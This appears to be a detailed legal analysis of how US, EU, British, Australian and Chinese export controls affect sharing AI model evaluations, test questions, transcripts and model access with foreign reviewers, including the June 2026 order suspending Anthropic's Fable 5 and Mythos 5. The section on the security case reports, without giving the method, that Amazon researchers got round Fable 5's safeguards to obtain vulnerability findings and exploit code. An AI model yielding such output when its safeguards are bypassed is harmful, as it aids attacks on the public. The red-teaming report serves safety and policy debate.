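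A reviewer's employer can also make a licence necessary. BIS's FAQs give the example of an Indian researcher on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department list that includes Huawei. Because the researcher still works for that organisation, a release to the researcher counts as a release to the organisation, and it needs a licence even if the technology could otherwise go to India without one. A researcher who has left such an organisation is subject to the ordinary nationality check. Academics often keep their university posts while they consult elsewhere, so a laboratory should ask about current appointments as well as who is paying for the review.

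The ITAR definition of a foreign person also covers organisations, including foreign governments, their agencies, and companies not organised to do business in the United States. It therefore covers UK AISI, which is part of the UK government. If a laboratory sends the institute a file, the rule may still apply even if the institute assigns an American employee to read it.

### Reviewers from allied countries

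EAR technology is easiest to share with nationals of the Australia Group's 43 members, which cooperate to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that certain biological technologies need no licence for these countries, which include most Western allies, and think this may be enough for many laboratories. In the example, the company may be able to show its British reviewer the 25 listed questions right away. It should still check each entry, because the allowance doesn't cover everything on the list.

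A South African reviewer would need another route, since South Africa isn't in the Australia Group. License Exception GOV might provide one. It covers transfers to a foreign ministry or agency, or an international organisation, that is working with the United States or an allied government on counterproliferation or biodefence. The recipient must use the technology for official, non-commercial purposes. A South African health agency in a joint biodefence programme might qualify, but a professor in Cape Town reviewing the questions for a fee wouldn't. UK AISI could be the right kind of recipient, though it will seldom need the exception because Britain is in the Australia Group.

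The ITAR are much stricter. They have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, and the newer one, for Britain and Australia, is fairly generous for most defence companies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the State Department found over three months that its Excluded Technology List ruled out only 18% of the licensing requests it received. But Bloomfield and colleagues report that all these exemptions exclude controlled information about biological agents. Sharing the 5 ITAR questions with a British reviewer therefore requires State Department authorisation, just as it would with a South African one.

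A foreign organisation approved by the State Department can often share unclassified material with its own employees from other countries. The eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* covers employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They must be in one of those countries or the United States, and normally have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If local law prevents an employer from sorting staff by nationality, the employer can instead rely on a security clearance, or on a non-disclosure agreement and screening for close contacts with prohibited countries.

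Both routes apply only to genuine employees. Under the ITAR, a contractor counts as a regular employee only if they meet several conditions, including working full time and exclusively for the organisation over a long term. Evaluation teams often depend on outside specialists who don't meet these conditions, such as someone who spends two days a month on biological tests.

### An all-American team

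Restricting a test to US persons inside the United States removes the deemed-export problem, but one EAR restriction still applies. US persons anywhere in the world may not, without permission, provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. Someone could argue that an American tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon has helped to design a biological weapon.

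Bloomfield and colleagues think this reading is wrong because testing a model in good faith is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. That seems right, but they note that BIS had given no explicit guidance, and a researcher who could go to prison may not want to rely on that argument. Using an all-American team doesn't solve this problem, since the restriction applies specifically to Americans.

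### A month for the licence, weeks for the test

Suppose the company applies for permission on the first day of a three-week test. Since either department may take a month or more, the company would finish testing before it could show the reviewer the results. If it first waited 45 days for a decision on whether the ITAR applied and then a month for a licence, the two applications would take about eleven weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues give no licensing statistics specific to AI tests, so their "month or more" is best read as an informed estimate.

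One evaluation may need several licences. A laboratory might share test questions with a Canadian colleague and ITAR data with a British contractor, then send a report to a European academic at a US university. A different agency may be responsible for each transfer and apply its own criteria. If the results lead the laboratory to improve the model's safeguards, discussing the improvements may also release controlled information.

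Under the EAR, only a person in the United States may apply for a licence to export from the country, so a reviewer abroad can't apply for one. Foreign reviewers generally can't obtain an ITAR export licence either, and a company must register with DDTC before it applies for one. EAR applicants must name every party to the transaction, which rules out the anonymous review that conferences use.

The best way to avoid the delay is to apply before a particular test begins. Both departments can issue multiyear authorisations that let a company share specified information repeatedly with named foreign parties. A laboratory that uses the same four British and Canadian experts for every model could get permission once and then work at its normal speed. However, the information is hard to describe in advance because evaluators are often looking for abilities that earlier models lacked. A new model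 might produce something the authorisation doesn't cover. The authorisation also wouldn't cover a reviewer added at the last minute.

### Real software flaws

Reviewers of cyber evaluations may receive details of a real flaw or a working attack on it. The Commerce Control List has entries related to "intrusion software", which is software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and then to extract or alter data or make the computer run outside instructions. The entries cover tools specially made to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A transcript in which a model explains step by step how to build an attack could fall under the technology entry.

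That entry doesn't apply to "vulnerability disclosure". The EAR defines this as reporting a flaw to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Security researchers rely on this exclusion to report flaws across borders without waiting for a licence.

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a hospital database and writes a working attack. The laboratory can send the technical details to the database's maker under the provision for vulnerability disclosure. It can't as easily use that provision to send them to a professor in London who is checking its claims about the model's hacking ability, because the professor isn't responsible for fixing the database. The laboratory would have a stronger case for sending them to a national computer-emergency team that coordinates repairs.

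The professor's more likely route is a licence exception for "authorized cybersecurity exports" (ACE), available since 2022. It covers most destinations, but not embargoed ones such as Iran and North Korea. It has tighter limits for recipients, especially government bodies, in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. Exporters also can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the owner's permission. The professor may therefore try the attack on a private copy of the database but not on a hospital's live system.

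It may be simpler for the laboratory to wait until the maker has repaired the flaw and published the details, because it can then share those details freely as published information. The unpublished attack method still needs a separate check.

### Technology control plans

A laboratory with foreign staff also has to stop controlled material from reaching the wrong colleague by accident. A technology control plan is a written set of measures for doing this. BIS looks for six elements when a licence application requires one:

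- management commitment to export compliance
- physical security
- information security
- screening of personnel
- training
- self-evaluation

Berkeley Lab's plans identify the controlled technology, name the person responsible for carrying out the plan, and separate restricted work from research the laboratory intends to publish. A plan doesn't authorise a transfer or remove a foreign person's need for a licence, but it helps the laboratory show that it can keep to the licence's terms.

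Just Security recommends that AI laboratories adopt these plans and comprehensively log how staff use internal models. Such models may be more capable than the public versions and may lack their safeguards, so an employee could obtain controlled information during ordinary work. Unlike a defence contractor, which usually knows which of its drawings are controlled, an AI laboratory may learn that an answer is controlled only after someone has read it. Civil liability for an unlicensed export doesn't depend on intent.

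For planned weapons tests, the laboratory can reduce this risk by having US persons run the most sensitive questions and read the answers first. They send doubtful answers to an export specialist and release the rest to the wider team. This takes time, and the first reviewers may not be the best biologists available, but it excludes fewer experts than closing the whole evaluation to foreigners. The arrangement should apply only to access to particular material, because the EAR don't regulate whom a company may hire.

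### The proposed safe harbour

In its submission to the White House on 27 October 2025, OpenAI asked for general authorisations to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These would let companies test without applying for a separate licence each time.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower version for biological tests, with an EAR licence exception and a matching ITAR exemption. Approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without case-by-case licences. Possible conditions include:

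- only nationals of specified low-risk countries
- biosecurity procedures and staff screening at the organisation
- records that the government can inspect
- periodic audits

They also want both departments to explain how existing licences apply to evaluations, set guaranteed response times, and confirm that genuine tests don't breach the limits on US persons. They would like the departments to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear tests too, but other agencies control much nuclear information, so the two departments can't do all of this alone.

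Two of the article's three authors, Khawam and Schnabel, run the Law Reform Institute, so the best-known test of the problem and the most detailed proposal for solving it come from the same small organisation. Both may still be sound, but independent figures on delayed or abandoned reviews would strengthen the case. A safe harbour also creates a security risk, because an audit may reveal that a recipient was unsuitable only after the information has been shared, whereas a licence lets officials examine the recipient first.

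The State Department may be able to try the idea without writing a new exemption, because the ITAR already allow DDTC to authorise exports for its own initiatives, including pilot programmes. A one-year pilot with a few laboratories and named evaluators would show whether faster access improved the tests and whether the safeguards worked.

The threat of liability may also do some good. A developer may be responsible for an unauthorised export if its public model gives controlled biological information to foreign users, so it has a reason to find out what the model can produce before releasing it. Bloomfield and colleagues want to preserve this incentive. Their safe harbour would largely do so, because it would protect sharing test results with approved reviewers but leave the developer responsible for the released model's output to the public.

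However, the evidence that testing creates can weaken the incentive to test. A developer that tests thoroughly may have written proof that its model produces controlled information, which would be damaging if it released the model anyway. A developer that barely tests remains liable for civil violations but has less evidence against it in its files. Liability therefore works better alongside a separate duty to test or a clear benefit for developers that test.

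When Just Security published its article, neither department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. The EAR's general list of exclusions had no entry for AI evaluations in April 2026, and neither did the ITAR's definitions of technical data and public domain in September. Guidance can also come through FAQs, individual licences or new exceptions elsewhere in the regulations, so a laboratory should check with both departments before relying on commentary from 2025. It can ask either department for an advisory opinion on a specific transfer, including whether a licence is likely, but a favourable opinion doesn't commit the department to granting one.

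## Giving foreign reviewers access to the model

Reviewers who read only transcripts depend on the questions the developer chose to ask. To test a claim properly, they often need to question the model themselves. The US rules on this kind of access are less settled than the rules on sharing test questions. For years the Commerce Department took the view that using software over the internet was not an export. In June 2026 it treated the use of two AI models as an export, and no court has decided whether it was right.

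### Weights, access and answers

Suppose the company with the 200 biology questions wants an expert in London to test its new model. It could send the expert a copy of the weights. It could keep the weights on its servers in California and let the expert use the model over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which receives prompts and returns answers. Or its own staff could run the expert's prompts and email back the answers.

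| What the expert gets | What leaves the company | Question under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A working copy of the model | Does the entry for weights apply, and will BIS enforce it? |
| Use over a network | Only the answers | Is using the model an export in itself? |
| Answers that staff have checked | Selected text | Does the text contain controlled technology? |

Sending the weights is the form of access that most clearly counts as an export. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The company would also export the weights if it copied them to a London data centre to speed up the connection, even if the expert never saw the file.

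The model's answers need the same check as any other transcript. If the company's staff run the prompts, a specialist can read each answer before it leaves California, but an expert using the API receives the answers before anyone has checked them. If the model explains how to produce ricin, the company may have exported the explanation before anyone could apply for a licence.

It is harder to say whether letting the expert use the model is an export even if every answer is harmless. BIS considered the equivalent question for ordinary software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied widely on these opinions, and they were still on BIS's website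 in June 2026. On that reasoning, the London expert needs no licence to use the model, although the company may need one for some of the answers.

AI models differ from the software BIS had in mind. An online accounting program gives its user accounts, while a chatbot may give its user instructions for making something on a control list. This difference is a reason to control the chatbot's answers, but it doesn't mean that the user has received the model.

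In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

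In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule introduced new controls on chips and added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covers the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

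The entry excludes open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to download. The London expert can therefore test an open model without a licence for the weights, however much computing power went into training it. The threshold is also a crude guide to danger, because a small model built to design pathogens would fall below it.

Companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, it still hadn't rescinded the rule. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule meant to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

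The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then examined the announcement at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. Commerce argued that it had only taken an initial step towards a new regulation. GAO disagreed in its decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule against anyone, and GAO considered that a final policy. GAO concluded that the policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect".

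The decision probably changes little in practice, because GAO can't force BIS to enforce anything, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out. Another firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), found in its mid-year review that the department had still not formally rescinded the rule. Some commentary on the June case, including Rozenshtein's, describes the rule as already rescinded. A company that relies on this and sends the weights of a large closed model to London without checking for a licence requirement or an exception may break a regulation that BIS isn't currently enforcing but could enforce again.

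### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

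On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, writing that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic's international Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 that day because the company was coordinating with the government on wider access, even though the law no longer prevented it. On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide, and Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored, without saying who had it.

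### Who lost access

Anthropic's summary did not match the letter's wording exactly. A Bloomberg report, reposted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

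A British reviewer in San Francisco with a green card is not a foreign person, so the nationality part of the order did not apply to them, although "any foreign national" would normally include them. Conversely, the words "any destination worldwide" seem to cover a US citizen working in London, whom Anthropic's summary leaves out.

None of this helped anyone while Anthropic kept the models off for all customers. It would matter more to a panel of ten reviewers, because a developer can check the citizenship, residency and location of ten people but not of hundreds of millions of users. Under the letter's terms, a developer could have kept reviewers on the panel without a licence if they were US citizens or green-card holders and were in the United States.

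Anthropic's foreign employees had no exemption at first. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrow control on the weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

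However, the exemption covered only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. For four days, a British engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one to use the version with more safeguards.

Outside evaluators got no general exemption, so they would have had to be on the approved list. Anthropic described the organisations on it as US ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Even at a listed organisation, a freelance specialist from abroad might not have counted as an employee. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so an approved evaluator could have lost access during a test.

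UK AISI was among the organisations that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. It was still evaluating the models when the order cut off its access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That is a single report, but it fits a shutdown that covered every customer. (The institute's loss of early access in September 2026 came from a White House request and not from an export order.)

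Companies that had been testing an earlier version of Mythos since April probably kept access to it. The licence requirement named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue, though it did not mention the April testers. HSF Kramer dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, which would mean the requirement covered those testers, but Anthropic gives the date as 9 June.

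### The security case for the order

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. If people could bypass the safeguards easily, hostile intelligence services could use the public model for some of the work that Anthropic had tried to reserve for trusted Mythos users. In the letter, Lutnick pointed to military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters account relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*.

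Bloomberg reported instead that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The two accounts may be compatible, since a letter can name a risk without giving evidence for it. Anthropic also said it had received no specific details of the concern in writing.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller defence. According to Rozenshtein, he said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release.

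Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing special. The company tested less capable models on the same material, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, even Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could get from a Chinese competitor.

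This is a strong reply to the Amazon report, but it comes from the company with the most to lose, and it covers only the vulnerabilities in that report. It can't rule out that a better attacker would have got more out of Fable 5. Outside reviewers would normally help settle such a dispute, but the shutdown left almost nobody outside Anthropic and the government able to repeat the test on the model itself.

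BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with an emergency on 12 June, unless the government had contrary evidence that it has not published.

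Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anyone who tested the model before 12 June tested different safeguards from those in place since 1 July, so their results should include the test date.

### How far an "is informed" letter can reach

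BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule, but it can skip this step by sending an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nvidia received such letters about some of its products in 2025.

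Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

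The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary licence applications. Kessler told the committee that they did not review this letter and that no law required them to. Skipping their review makes the power fast enough for an emergency, but also easier to misuse. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B). Kessler's general point about "is informed" letters doesn't settle that question, because an exemption from the licensing process is not necessarily an exemption from the section 4817 process.

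### The legal objections

The most serious objection is that the London expert never receives the model. A deemed export inside the United States requires a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access doesn't qualify because it doesn't reveal the technology. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, a Fable user sees only a reply, not the weights, architecture or source code. For users outside the country, the department would have to show that a model had been "sent" abroad even though its weights stayed on the same servers.

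Commerce could respond that users can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories do this. But the same reasoning would apply to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The EAR still leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export.

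The department also has to show that the model counts as "technology" for some item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify such an item. The regulation's examples of technology include "models", but that word dates from at least 1996 and did not refer to AI.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument: some of the model's answers are technology, and the user plainly receives those. This would justify controls on dangerous answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The letter also targeted the models without mentioning particular answers.

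The order also covered more countries than Section 744.22, which deals with military-intelligence users in a short list of countries. It applied to a hospital in Canada and a safety researcher in Britain. The government's best reply is probably that a ban limited to listed countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through another country. A worldwide ban might therefore be useful, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this section to impose one.

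Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software, because it had offered Fable 5 so widely. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not published it to them. The exclusion is more useful as a fallback, in case a court decides that using a model amounts to receiving it.

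The critics have the better argument about ordinary use over a network. Their argument is much weaker for employees who handle the weights directly, because those employees do receive the technology. A developer should therefore not assume that a future court ruling on API access would also exempt foreign employees who handle the weights.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued in a federal court in Washington to have the order struck down. The company used Fable 5 to build and run its product, and its development team included Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

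Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The emergency-powers law protects "informational materials", which Legion said included Fable and its answers. That argument may have been irrelevant, because the letter's stated grounds came from the export-control law, which has no identical protection.

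The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An 18-day order is hard to challenge because it will probably end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful.

### Planning a review around another order

The department lifted the order without giving up its legal theory. Lutnick's letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for exports "including deemed export", written as if use of the models could still be a deemed export. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. Kessler told the committee that other companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary pre-release process.

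BIS could make this more predictable by publishing a control. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list, once the government has identified which technical features concern it. Developers could then check a model against the published criteria before inviting reviewers.

Until then, a developer can prepare for a sudden order by recording each reviewer's citizenship, residency and location, although collecting nationality raises data-protection questions. It should also ask reviewers to save their prompts and the model's answers as they work. The June order applied to the models, so transcripts that reviewers already had seem to have needed only the ordinary export check.

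If an order cut off the London expert's access, a US citizen in California could run the remaining prompts and send back the answers after a specialist had checked them. This would be slow, and the expert could not follow up on an odd answer immediately. The developer should ask BIS first, because it might decide that an expert who directs every prompt is using the model through someone else.

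## Checking export and security rules outside the United States

Suppose the company in California may lawfully show its biology questions to the expert in London. The expert corrects one of the model's answers, adds notes and emails the file back. US export law doesn't restrict technology coming into the country, but the email is an export from Britain, so the expert has to check British law before sending it. If the expert copies a colleague in Bangalore, both British and US rules apply, because the file leaves Britain and still contains American technology. A laboratory therefore has to plan for the reviewers' replies as well as the package it sends them.

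### American rules on re-exports

Under the EAR, a transfer from one foreign country to another is a re-export. The expert in London needs a US licence to send the questions to Bangalore if the company would have needed one to send them there directly. Showing the controlled questions to a visiting Indian researcher also counts as a re-export to India, even if the file never leaves London.

The expert's own notes are harder to classify because they may mix British expertise with American technology. Under the EAR's "de minimis" rule, such a mixture is generally free of US control if the controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations such as Iran. Anyone relying on this rule for technology must first send BIS a one-time report. The rule is hard to apply to peer review, since it is unclear how anyone would price one paragraph of a six-page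 critique. The expert would do better to refer to "question 41" and leave out the question's technical content.

The ITAR have no such threshold, so even a small amount of American technical data keeps the whole document under State Department control. They also restrict transfers within a single foreign country. If the State Department has authorised a release to one British university, an expert there can't pass the data to another one in Britain without further permission.

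### The European Union

The EU's main law on items with both civilian and military uses is Regulation 2021/821. Under it, exports include sending listed technology outside the EU's customs territory by email or other electronic means, reading it out over the telephone, and making it available electronically to someone outside the EU. A laboratory in Berlin that lets an expert in Boston open a controlled protocol has therefore exported it, even if the protocol stays on the laboratory's own server.

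The same laboratory can usually send the protocol to Paris without a licence, because only a short list of especially sensitive items needs permission to move within the EU. It can also usually show the protocol to an Indian colleague who lives in Berlin. The regulation has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so the technology's destination matters rather than the recipient's nationality.

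The rules on "technical assistance" come closer to the American approach. Technical assistance includes advice, training and passing on working knowledge, so it could include a reviewer telling a laboratory how to correct its protocol. The rules cover help given from the EU to another country, and help given inside the EU to a resident of another country who is there temporarily. Because the test is residence rather than nationality, an Indian researcher visiting from Bangalore might come under the rules when an Indian colleague living in Berlin would not.

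Most reviews won't need permission under these rules. The rules require permission when the help relates to a listed item and the authorities have told the provider that the item may be intended for certain uses, including weapons of mass destruction. A provider who knows of such a use has to notify the authorities, who then decide whether the help needs permission. Help to residents of nine partner countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States, is exempt.

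A general authorisation allows many exports of listed technology itself to the same nine partners without an application for each export. It excludes some items, including the listed pathogens and toxins themselves, so a laboratory needs to check the exact entry. No such authorisation covers China or India.

Controls on technology don't apply to basic scientific research, which the regulation defines as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". An AI evaluation often won't qualify, because it is meant to find out whether a particular model is safe to release. Intending to publish doesn't exempt research either, as the Dutch government's treatment of the H5N1 flu paper showed. Information already available without restrictions is also exempt.

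The EU's 2025 update added quantum computers and more chip-making equipment to its control list, which still had no entry for model weights. National authorities can nonetheless require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for a weapons programme. This power resembles the American "is informed" letter but has narrower grounds.

### Britain

Britain kept the EU's basic approach after Brexit. Sending a listed protocol abroad by email, shared drive or video call can require a licence, whatever the recipient's nationality. Under British law, sharing it with a British citizen in Boston is therefore an export, while sharing it with an American in London is not. Sending a file from London to Berlin now counts as an export too, though an open general licence covers most listed dual-use items if the exporter registers and follows the conditions.

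Separate controls on weapons of mass destruction can also cover unlisted technology and any way of sharing it, including a conversation in person. They can even apply to a transfer within Britain if the person making it knows that the technology is for such a weapon outside the country. British nationals and companies must follow these controls abroad too, whatever the recipient's nationality, so they would still apply to a British biologist working in Singapore.

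These controls normally apply when a person knows of a weapons purpose or has received a government warning, and a reviewer who grades a model's answers for a developer would rarely know of such a purpose. Defensive work can still be covered, because the definition of a weapons purpose includes work connected with detecting and identifying chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A reviewer asked to help a foreign military laboratory with detection should therefore ask the British export authority first.

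Foreigners who want to research sensitive subjects at British universities may also need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which exempts citizens of some allied countries. This is an immigration check, so it matters more for someone taking up a research post than for a professor in Bangalore reviewing one file.

### Australia's exemption for partners

Australia moved towards the American system in 2024. Its controls had mostly covered technology that left the country. Since 1 September 2024, a person can also need a permit to show listed technology to a foreigner inside Australia, or to pass on some Australian technology after it has gone abroad. Criminal penalties for these new offences began six months later.

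The same reforms removed many permit requirements among Australia, Britain and the United States. For example, a laboratory in Sydney may want three colleagues in its office to review a listed protocol. It can generally show the protocol to a British citizen under the partner exemption. It can show it to a Canadian because Canada is on a separate list of countries whose citizens and permanent residents don't need a permit for this kind of release. The laboratory would need a permit or another exception to show it to an Indian citizen with no other status. The reforms also exempt fundamental research, but this is little help with material that the laboratory intends to keep secret.

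The partner exemption doesn't cover every technology, and Australia can only waive its own requirements. A reviewer in Sydney may be free to send notes to California while the Californian company still needs State Department permission to send the five ITAR questions to Sydney. A reviewer therefore has to check each direction separately, even though the two governments describe these arrangements as one licence-free environment.

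| Law | Sending listed technology abroad | Showing it to a foreigner at home |
|---|---|---|
| US: EAR and ITAR | Export | Export to the person's country or countries |
| EU: Regulation 2021/821 | Export | Usually free, with limits on weapons-related help to visitors |
| Britain | Export | Usually free, unless it is for a weapon abroad |
| Australia | Export, with an exemption for Britain and the US | Permit needed unless an exception applies |
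| China: dual-use controls | Export | Export, if a Chinese person or organisation provides it |
| China: technology catalogue | Export | Not an export until the technology leaves China |

### China's two export systems

China has one set of controls for dual-use items and another for technologies in a catalogue that the commerce and science ministries maintain. Like the American controls, the dual-use controls cover releases to foreigners inside the country. They can also apply outside China. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, compares one clause of the dual-use regulation with the American rules on re-exports and foreign-made goods. The clause covers specific items of Chinese origin, and it is less automatic than the American rules because the commerce ministry only "may require" permission.

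The technology catalogue matters most for AI models. It already had a few AI entries, some quite narrow. For example, according to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*, the catalogue restricted speech synthesis and AI interactive interfaces only where the technology was exclusively for Chinese and ethnic minority languages.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them related to AI (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban the export of some, such as AI-driven generation of malicious code, and require a licence for others, such as AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The public could comment until 15 November.

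According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, by the journalist Rong Zhihui, 荣 (2026), large models would need a licence if they pass any one of three thresholds: 10^26 computing operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The first matches the threshold in the American entry for weights. The third makes it harder to plan a review, because a model may enter or leave the top ten between the invitation and the test.

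Agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by themselves, have separate thresholds. One covers an agent that can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, divide the work with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the subtasks. Another covers an agent that can use at least 200 outside tools and pick the right one 90% of the time. The evaluation that a laboratory wants outsiders to check may itself show that an agent has passed one of these thresholds and that the laboratory therefore needs a licence.

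A model's training data can also bring it under the controls. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, says the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", however small the model is. An outside evaluator normally can't tell which data a laboratory used and has to rely on what the laboratory reports.

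### Network access, local copies and open release

In the CCTV News (央视新闻) transcript *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce explained that the rules apply when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad is therefore an export, but letting people abroad use it through an API, website, app or online software service isn't. Providing a lightweight version that runs on a user's own device isn't an export either.

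This is nearly the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which treated foreigners' use of two Anthropic models as an export. Under the rules as written, a European evaluator could have tested a restricted Chinese model over a network more easily than Mythos 5 during those 18 days. That may change, because Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

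The proposed controls don't cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, is closed, so the exclusion doesn't apply to it.

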